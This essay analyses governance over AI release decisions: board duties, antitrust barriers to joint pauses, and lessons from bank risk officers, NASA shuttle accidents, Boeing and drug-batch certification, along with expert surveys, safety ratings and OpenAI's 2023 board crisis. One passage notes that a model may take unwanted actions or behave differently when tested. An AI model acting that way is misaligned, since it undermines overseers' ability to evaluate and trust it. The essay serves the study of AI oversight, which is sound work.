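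The duty wouldn't require the board to delay Heron. If the directors read the results, questioned the head of safety for an hour and approved the launch, they would almost certainly be safe from an oversight claim. The duty requires them to make an honest attempt to have a monitoring system, but the system doesn't have to work. Any damages would go to the company rather than to people the model had hurt.

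Delaware's courts have also been reluctant to use this duty against directors who only took a large business risk. In 2009, the Court of Chancery rejected a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the bank's mortgage losses coming. Most successful claims involve a company that broke the law, so SB 53 could matter more than its fines suggest. Delaware doesn't allow directors to knowingly break the law, however profitable it may be. If Heron's launch would violate the company's framework, its directors can't choose to pay the $1 million penalty to avoid a $25 billion loss. They could still change the framework first, but they would have to do it openly enough for a judge to believe they had acted in good faith.

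### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

American antitrust law generally leaves a company free to delay a release on its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company acting alone has made no agreement. But if Heron's company and its rival promise each other to wait three weeks, they have agreed to keep products off the market. Customers who paid more or got less as a result could sue for three times their losses.

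The companies could argue that the pause made everyone safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that the association couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Judges might treat a narrow safety standard more leniently than a ban on bidding, especially if it left companies free to compete in other ways. An agreement on the pace of progress would be harder to defend.

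A joint pause is one of the best ways to make pausing affordable, because it would lower the threshold for Heron's shareholders from 2.5% to 0.5%, but it could get both companies sued.

Four subscribers to AI services tested this in September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they sued the four companies in a California federal court on behalf of paying customers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Their main evidence is an essay Amodei published on September 12, calling for the industry to pace its progress, and the public responses of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who each agreed the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several of the companies asked governments to support a global effort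 to slow automated AI development.

The subscribers don't object to a company that slows down on its own, or to companies that ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They will probably struggle most to show that public praise for an essay amounts to an agreement. Rivals may legally watch each other and act alike, as long as each decides for itself. Still, it helps the subscribers' case that leaders of four rival companies backed the same idea on the same day.

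Amodei had foreseen the difficulty. In his essay, he asked the US government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. These positions can be reconciled, because companies can already publish test methods, warn each other about a dangerous weakness and pause their own models, and they need legal cover mainly for agreeing to slow down together.

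Companies could abuse a formal exemption by using safety talks to divide up customers or shut out smaller competitors. Regulators could reduce that risk by leaving the law unchanged and publishing guidance on the kinds of cooperation they accept.

But guidance binds only the regulators who issue it. The Justice Department can already review a proposed agreement and state that it doesn't intend to sue, but private customers can still sue. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because companies that join a voluntary agreement approved under it can use the approval as a defence in court. Congress could instead require every company to wait. The companies would then be obeying a law rather than following a private agreement, and a safety officer would no longer have to persuade the chief executive to let a rival go first.

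## What studies of banks and inquiries into accidents show

The law lets AI companies decide how much power a head of safety has, and few of them have had one for long. Banks, aircraft makers, drug manufacturers and NASA have decades of experience with similar jobs. Creating the job seems to achieve little by itself. The holder also needs access to whoever makes the final decision, and enough independence to keep objecting when a delay is expensive.

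### Do risk officers make banks safer?

American banks entered the financial crisis of 2007–2008 with very different risk departments. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) compared 72 listed banks that held 78% of the assets in the US banking system. It gave each bank a yearly score for the strength of its risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive with pay close to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had an independent member who had worked in finance.

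The measure of danger was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which averaged 4.7% between 1995 and 2010. If a bank's score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an ordinary bank and a fairly good one), its losses on those days were 5.4% to 13.2% smaller the following year, depending on the method. That would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. During the crisis, banks with a pre-crisis score one standard deviation higher had losses about 10.6% smaller. These reductions are useful but would hardly save a bank heading for bankruptcy.

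A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a strong risk officer, even if the officer has no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences in culture. But a new chief executive might sell risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year. So they also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of its size had strengthened their controls around the time of Russia's 1998 financial crisis, and the link with lower risk remained. Banks of similar size may still face the same regulators and markets, so the link could still have another cause. Ellul and Yerramilli think both that strong risk officers restrain banks and that cautious banks choose strong risk officers.

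It is also unclear which part of the score matters. During the crisis, smaller losses on the worst days were associated mainly with an active and experienced board committee, not with a well-paid risk officer. Over the longer period, neither had a clear effect on its own when each bank was compared with itself over time. Simply having a risk officer can't explain which banks did better in the crisis, because by 2008 Ellul and Yerramilli counted one at every bank.

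The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to create a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

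They found no effect on risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports their later results, for 2005 to 2018. Of 120 statistical tests, 3% linked the new committees and officers to lower risk, 14% linked them to higher risk, and 83% showed no significant change.

This is stronger evidence about cause and effect than the earlier study provides, but on a narrower question. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give that person little power. Dodd-Frank required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could tell from public documents only whether the post existed, not whether the officer reported to both. They concluded that other aspects of risk management may matter more, which is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's result.

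Other research on banks is mixed. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Jiang that found risk committees reduced several kinds of risk after Dodd-Frank. The paper itself examines a 2018 law that freed many banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets from stricter supervision, including the requirement to have a chief risk officer. These banks then took more risk than smaller banks that the change didn't affect, and they also became more profitable. But the law also relaxed the rules on stress tests, capital planning and much else, so the study can't isolate the effect of the risk officer.

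A risk officer may even encourage risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) looked at why banks bought so many new and complex derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. They suggest that these officers arrived aiming to get the most profit for a given amount of risk. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell explains that the officers came to see a wide safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money and used derivatives to raise risk to the limit the rules allowed. Having a risk officer may also have made other managers less careful.

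An AI company could have the same problem. If its rules allow 1 successful attack in 40, as at Heron's company, the head of safety could treat that limit as a target and help the product team just meet it, even if a safer version would take only another week. The head of product might then stop worrying about the danger because that was the head of safety's job.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

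Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether a bank's performance in the crisis depended on whom its risk officer reported to. They started with 372 American banks but could find reporting lines for only 85, most of them large. Shares in these 85 banks lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008.

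Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 to 37 points lower. Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no clear difference. Having a board risk committee was associated with lower returns unless the committee met about six or seven times a year.

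These differences are probably too large to take literally. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported directly to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One of the seven banks doing 70 points better for some unrelated reason would be enough to raise the group's average by 10 points. A board that wants to hear from its risk officer may also be more careful in other ways. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to separate these explanations.

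They also measured outcomes for shareholders, not the public. A risk officer who protects the share price would have a reason to stop a reckless loan, but might not object to a release whose worst consequences fell on other people. Still, the result makes sense, because a risk officer who reports to the board can warn the directors without first persuading the chief executive.

### Did bankers with more shares take less risk?

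*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 American banks and investment banks and found no sign that executives who owned more shares were more careful about a crash. At the end of 2006, the average chief executive stood to gain about $1.1 million from a 1% rise in the share price. Banks where this gain was one standard deviation larger had returns 9.6 percentage points lower from July 2007 to December 2008. Stock options and cash bonuses, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no clear link with worse returns.

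The chief executives didn't seem to expect the crash. On average they lost at least $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of them reported no share sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none who had hedged against a fall. The two researchers think these executives took risks they mistakenly thought were good for shareholders.

The 9.6-point difference doesn't prove that shareholdings caused the risk-taking. The dollar value of a chief executive's shares depends partly on how much the bank's share price rose in the boom, and the riskiest banks' shares may have risen most. Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for each bank's size and its returns in 2006, but not for everything that could have raised its share price in earlier years. When they used the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned instead of the dollar value, the link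 with returns was no longer statistically significant.

*Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* sets out the rival explanation that pay encouraged executives to take risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. An executive who lost $30 million in the crash may have sold $100 million of shares in the years before it. Aebi and colleagues cite a study which found that top executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had taken out large sums since 2000.

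The two explanations call for different remedies. If executives knew about the danger and expected to sell in time, making them hold their shares longer should help. If they underestimated it, they would have taken the same risks even with shares they couldn't sell. An AI company probably has some people of each kind, so deferred pay can't replace someone who can challenge a confident chief executive.

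### Challenger: a warning that stopped halfway

Accident inquiries can show what happens in the last few hours before a decision, which statistics can't. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints, letting hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight.

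Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disputed the evidence in a conference call. But one said he wouldn't launch against the advice of the contractor, Thiokol, which gave the company something close to a veto. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. A senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend a launch without giving the engineers a vote. A joint failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

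President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice under pressure from Marshall, to accommodate a major customer. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never learned that the engineers had objected, because Marshall's managers considered the question settled and didn't tell them. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call.

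After earlier damage to the seals, a Marshall manager had also placed a formal constraint on further launches, which required NASA to deal with the problem before the next flight. The same manager then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and senior officials didn't know about the waivers. A release rule at an AI company would be just as weak if the person responsible for the launch date could waive it without telling the board.

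The engineers had a good argument but presented it badly. They focused on the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. This information was available before the launch, but nobody had put it together in time.

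NASA redesigned the joints and didn't fly another shuttle for 32 months. It also created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator, but most of the people who worked on shuttle safety still depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit, but they could only ask for the pictures. The manager who chaired the mission team looked for an official requirement for them, found none, and cancelled the request. *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven.

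The managers heard a summary, based on a computer model designed for debris hundreds of times smaller, that the foam had probably not endangered the shuttle. Much of the engineers' doubt had disappeared as the analysis moved up the hierarchy. Safety staff attended the meetings this time but said little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, noted that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe but needed the pictures to do so. Before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers had also felt they had to prove that it would fail.

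Managers were also trying to meet a deadline for building the International Space Station, and NASA had given them a screensaver that counted down to the date. The investigators found that the pressure to meet the deadline had influenced decisions about the foam, though they didn't think anyone had knowingly traded lives for the schedule.

The Columbia investigators recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this group could grant waivers, and it would decide which events counted as abnormal and check for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Under this arrangement, the Marshall manager could not have waived the constraint on Challenger's seals, and the head of Columbia's mission team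 could not have decided alone that a foam strike was routine.

NASA adopted the idea in 2005 and gave the authority to its chief engineer, but soon split it into separate lines for engineering, safety and health. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety refused to support the next shuttle launch because more foam might come off. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They didn't fight the decision, because the astronauts could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely.

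So Griffin, as head of the agency, could still overrule the new authority, but he had to hear the objections, overrule two named officials and take public responsibility for the risk. That is a large improvement on 1986, when the people at the top didn't know that anyone had objected. The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a launch with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster will usually succeed.

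### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's plane

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, faulty readings from a single sensor had caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Unlike an AI company, Boeing needed a government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to certify its product before customers could use it. But the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf.

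These employees could refuse to approve part of the design, but Boeing paid them and its managers influenced their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived possible undue pressure, according to a September 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee. Boeing also had a strong reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the new model required pilots to train in a simulator.

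The FAA had a veto but lacked important information. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials didn't know how much it had changed.

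A right to halt doesn't help much if the person who holds it hopes that a repair will arrive before the next accident. After the first crash, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that the planes could have about 15 more fatal crashes over their lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency could have grounded them, but it relied partly on new instructions to pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came three months later. The FAA grounded the plane only after China, the EU and others had done so, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

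In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with their work. Boeing had already moved its engineers under a chief engineer instead of the managers of each aircraft programme. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the new law found that these employees had become more independent, but that Boeing could still punish them through their salaries and the rankings that decided who would lose work in a downturn. For the engineer who ran Heron's shortened test, who controls their salary and ranking would matter more than a promise of independence.

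### A veto over every batch of medicine

Since the 1970s, the EU has required drug manufacturers to have a Qualified Person, an employee or contractor who must certify each batch of medicine before anyone can sell it and can therefore veto its release. This person usually has a university degree in pharmacy or a related science and at least two years' practical experience. The manufacturer's licence names the Qualified Person, so the company can't quietly give the job to someone else.

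Suppose a factory makes 200,000 tablets, and tests find too little of the active ingredient in some of them. The Qualified Person refuses to certify the batch. The chief executive can't sign instead, and if the company sold the tablets anyway, it would break the law and could lose its licence. An unsigned batch stays in the warehouse by default, even if nobody has proved that it would hurt anyone.

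A Qualified Person who fails in these duties can lose the right to do the job. This gives them a personal reason to refuse, and something to tell a boss who wants a signature. They don't have to repeat every test, but they must make sure they have good grounds to trust any work by others that they rely on.

The arrangement still has weaknesses, because the company pays the Qualified Person and can replace them as long as it tells the regulator. A company with several Qualified Persons could try to find a more agreeable one, although inspectors can check the records. At American drug makers, the quality-control unit has the power to reject batches, so a department can hold the veto rather than a named person.

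The Qualified Person's job is also narrower than a head of safety's. Regulators have already decided that the medicine's benefits justify its risks, and the Qualified Person checks that each batch matches the approved version. If the Qualified Person refuses, the company usually loses one batch. If the head of safety at Heron's company refused a release, shareholders could lose $25 billion, and no regulator would have decided beforehand what counted as safe.

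### What an AI company can copy

Several of these arrangements would work without precise measurements of risk. A company can hold a model back until its developers have shown it is safe enough. It can allow only people outside the product team to waive a test. The chief executive and the directors can ask to hear directly from anyone who still objects, which would have taken NASA's leaders a few minutes on the night before the *Challenger* launch. The board can set the head of safety's budget and pay.

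A numerical veto like the Qualified Person's is harder to copy. A tablet either contains the right amount of the active ingredient or it doesn't, but the risk of releasing an AI model is harder to measure. If testers get past Heron's safeguard in 3 of 40 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Even if they knew the exact rate, they couldn't easily work out how much it raised the chance of a disaster. The head of product could dispute every step of the estimate, and the head of safety would often have to rely on judgement to refuse a release.

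AI companies also have fewer past failures to learn from than banks, which have centuries of bad loans, or aircraft investigators, who have thousands of crashes. AI companies have had incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but they can't count how often models with certain test results went on to cause a catastrophe. *Challenger*'s engineers had 24 earlier flights with the same basic boosters, while Heron's testers may have two or three earlier models that differ from Heron in important ways.

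AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) lists further differences. AI changes every few months, while the technology in a nuclear power plant changes slowly. Criminals may look for gaps in a model's safeguards, and the model may take actions that nobody wanted. Unlike a rubber seal, it may also behave differently because someone is testing it. The commentary suggests borrowing from fields such as cybersecurity, for dealing with attackers, and environmental regulation, for harm that falls on outsiders. That seems sensible, although a company that borrowed a little from each could end up with so many procedures that nobody knew who was allowed to stop a release.

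AI companies also lack the licences that give vetoes in other industries much of their force. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and a drug factory can't operate without its Qualified Person. The European Commission can restrict or recall an AI model, but no frontier company needs a government licence to release one. Nor does a head of safety have a professional licence to lose. A company could still register its head of safety with the EU's AI Office and promise to explain any replacement within a few days. The chief executive would then have to give the regulator a reason for appointing somebody more agreeable before a launch.

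## What expert surveys and outside ratings find

Experts on AI governance mostly agree that AI companies should have risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors. Outside raters give most companies poor marks for how they manage severe risks. But these surveys and ratings mainly cover whether the right posts and rules exist, and provide much less evidence about who would win an argument over a release.

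### What experts wanted in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts how companies should behave if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one replied, in April and May 2023. Of these, 25 worked at AI companies, and most of the others at universities, think tanks or nonprofits. They rated up to 50 statements, 20 of them optional, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

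| What the company should do | Agreed | Average score, AI company staff | Average score, academics | Average score, think tanks and nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 47 of 51 | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Have an internal audit team that reports directly to the board | 44 of 51 | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Have at least two people make critical decisions | 32 of 38 | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
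| Have a board risk committee | 30 of 37 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Have a chief risk officer | 30 of 38 | 1.53 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Treat internal deployment much like a release | 28 of 36 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.50 |

Only one respondent disagreed with having a chief risk officer, while seven were neutral or didn't know. The 41 experts who never replied may have been less enthusiastic, but even if all of them opposed pausing, 47 of the 92 would still have supported it.

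On average, company staff liked the list of 50 practices more than academics did. They were less keen on pausing, as one would expect of people whose employers would bear the cost, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The other two groups also had only about a dozen people each.

The wording of the statements is a bigger problem. The statement about pausing didn't specify who decides that a capability is "sufficiently dangerous", who can order the pause or who can end it. Heron's head of safety, head of product and chief executive could all agree with it and still argue about the 3 successful attacks in 40. The statement about a chief risk officer described a senior executive responsible for risk management, with no power to refuse anything. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract wording increased agreement.

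When asked to suggest missing practices, one respondent came closer to asking for a veto, proposing controls to stop any individual or group from deploying an advanced system that the company's governance process had found potentially harmful or illegal. Another suggested the three lines of defense model. Nobody else rated these ideas, so the survey doesn't show how much support they had.

The survey is also old. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that the leading companies had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team, but Anthropic and OpenAI now both have board committees on safety. Experts may also have changed their minds. Holden Karnofsky took part in the survey and later argued against Anthropic's promise to pause, but the answers were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether he supported pausing in 2023.

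### How the AI Safety Index sets its grades

The Future of Life Institute collected company documents, test results and news reports for the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. It also sent each company 35 questions, including 16 on whistleblowing and three on internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The institute sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas and gave it to seven outside experts.

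Each expert graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each of the six areas, then averaged those six results to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
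| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Small differences in score can change a grade. OpenAI lost the C+ it had received in December 2025 because it scored 2.28, just below the required 2.3.

The power to stop a release has no separate grade in the last two columns. Most of the evidence on it is under "risk governance", one of four indicators for safety frameworks. That indicator covers who makes decisions, who challenges them, who audits the process and who oversees it, along with the company's culture and openness. The governance and accountability grade has one indicator for legal structure and three for whistleblowing, so Anthropic's B could reflect its published whistleblowing policy more than its trust.

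The written findings are more useful than the grades. The Future of Life Institute couldn't determine which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. Meta's April 2026 framework requires the chief AI officer to approve a release but doesn't specify what power the board has over that decision. xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, so one reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

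A company could fix such a problem without improving its overall grade much. Suppose OpenAI followed the index's advice and stopped its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers raised the grade for its safety framework from C+ to B+. Its overall score would rise by a sixth of a point, to about 2.45. A one-letter improvement in information sharing, where one indicator is whether the company answered the institute's questions, would raise the score by the same amount.

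### Where the raters disagree

The rating organisation SaferAI uses a checklist instead of a panel's overall judgement. Its study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other industries. A checklist shows where a company lost points, and another rater can repeat the scoring. But a company can gain points by adding the right sentence to a document. A panel is harder to satisfy that way, but nobody can check how it reached a grade.

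SaferAI's 2025 ratings gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, thought Google did some good safety research but made few firm commitments. A year later, the index's panel put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Both companies had updated their frameworks in between, so the two raters graded different versions. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

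These raters overlap, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate studies would be. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and some of SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own panel sets the grades. Two members of that panel, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, also answered the 2023 survey.

Raters disagree most clearly about Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The index recommends restoring the promise, and one reviewer thought that dropping it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. GovAI ended up more sympathetic to the change. The index's panel still gave Anthropic's framework its highest grade, partly because the document was the most detailed. A detailed framework can be easier to assess but give management more freedom to release a model.

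Raters can even describe the same rule differently. GovAI's summary of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy says the board and the trust must approve any report that relies partly on the marginal risk argument. The Future of Life Institute, describing version 3.2, says they must approve a report only if the argument plays a major role in it. Anthropic's log of changes between those versions doesn't mention this rule, so GovAI probably simplified it, making the trust's veto seem much broader than it is.

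The index's averages can also hide disagreements within the panel. An A and an F average to a C, just as two Cs do. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it reports that reviewers differed over the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, all of which got an F. Some found little to assess, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies.

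### What raters cannot see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its practices.

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition warned of a persistent gap between published frameworks and what companies do. Suppose Heron's company publishes a rule that the head of safety must approve every release, but the last person to refuse lost their job. A rival describes its safety staff as advisers, but its chief executive has delayed three models on their advice. Someone who read only the two frameworks would give Heron's company the better grade.

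The index's entry on oversight, for example, cites the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to reverse a decision. It doesn't mention the committee chair's testimony about delayed models, although he gave it in May 2026, before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

Answering questions candidly can also attract criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain when outside testing took place relative to internal deployment, and it admitted that testing finished after staff had been using the model widely for some time. The index advised OpenAI to assess risks before broad internal use, but gave no such advice to companies that had not disclosed which came first.

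The panel looks beyond the documents when a dispute becomes public. It thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The panel doesn't see disputes that are resolved privately, including any in which a safety officer backs down.

An anonymous survey of employees could uncover some of these, as Boeing's internal survey did when it found signs of undue pressure on the employees who certified its planes. A rater could ask AI companies to let an outside body question their safety staff every year. The outside body should ask whether managers have overruled them, whether they have kept a concern to themselves, and whether an objection has ever changed a decision. If a company refused, the rater could report the refusal.

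### Checking whether companies follow their own rules

An outside reviewer with access to internal records could learn much more than a rater. Anthropic promises to hire outsiders about once a year to check its procedures. They could find out whether the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a release when the policy required it, and whether the board received the internal criticism.

The policy is much stricter about the outsiders who review risk reports. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on working for it and similar companies. The trust must approve them, and they must publish their findings. Anthropic sets none of these conditions for the yearly review of its procedures, so it could choose a friendly reviewer and keep the results private without breaking its policy. Applying the same conditions to both reviews would be a simple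 improvement.

As of July 2026, Anthropic's log of policy updates contained findings from the company's own 2024 review but none from an outside review. The company's review found two lapses besides the late tests and missing techniques. Anthropic had replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy without amending the policy's text, which one reading of the policy required. In another area, it hadn't designed its tests to show the safety margin the policy called for.

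In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded at least partly by changing or clarifying the policy. That may have been sensible, since some of the original requirements were ambiguous or beyond what its tests could show. But an outside reviewer might have told the company to improve the tests instead. The published findings cover only how staff designed and ran the tests, not whether the right people approved the resulting decisions.

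METR has also been involved in a review of Anthropic's policy. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports people who want to report dangers at AI companies, writes that Anthropic used that review to share some information about how employees used its whistleblowing system. AIWI wants companies to regularly publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often people suffer retaliation. A rise in anonymous reports could mean employees have become more afraid of their managers, even if the written policy hasn't changed.

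According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's new AI law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. As in California, those frameworks must cover how a company reviews its risk assessments. An auditor could therefore ask who reviewed Heron's test results, when they saw them and what happened to their objections.

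## Disputes over safety and speed, up to 2025

Outsiders know roughly who objected, when, and what happened next in a few disputes, because the people involved resigned, talked to reporters or testified in court. Most of these disputes were at OpenAI, whose former staff seem to have spoken out more than those of other companies, so they can't show whether OpenAI handled such disputes worse than its rivals.

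### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI, including the business that sold ChatGPT. Its directors had unusually wide legal freedom to put safety before money. Three of the six worked for the company: the chief executive Sam Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work there and held no equity in it. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13 billion, but Microsoft had no seat on the board.

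On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

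The directors gave no examples in public and apparently few in private. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them and considered the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Murati also pressed them for a fuller justification. On Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming company Twitch. Shear threatened to resign too unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

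Nadella had no vote, but he could offer OpenAI's staff other jobs. Early on Monday, he announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team (Robison, 2023). Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could take in many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to join the subsidiary unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

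Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back within days. Press reports at the time said that the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the deal in doubt. Some had other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

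Late on Tuesday, November 21, the directors gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. In return, Altman agreed to an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024.

### Was it about safety?

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. As Stokel-Walker notes, the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. It found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct didn't oblige them to. It also criticised them for acting without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. OpenAI never published the full report, and Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought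 Altman back.

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Toner said on a podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor and Summers, members of the new board, rejected the criticism and pointed to the review.

The review and the former directors may both be right. Directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about it, even if they aren't worried about any particular model.

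The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026 produced more evidence. Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and now owns a rival, claimed that its leaders had abandoned its charitable purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict doesn't settle who told the truth about Altman's dismissal, because the court was not deciding whether the board had been right to dismiss him.

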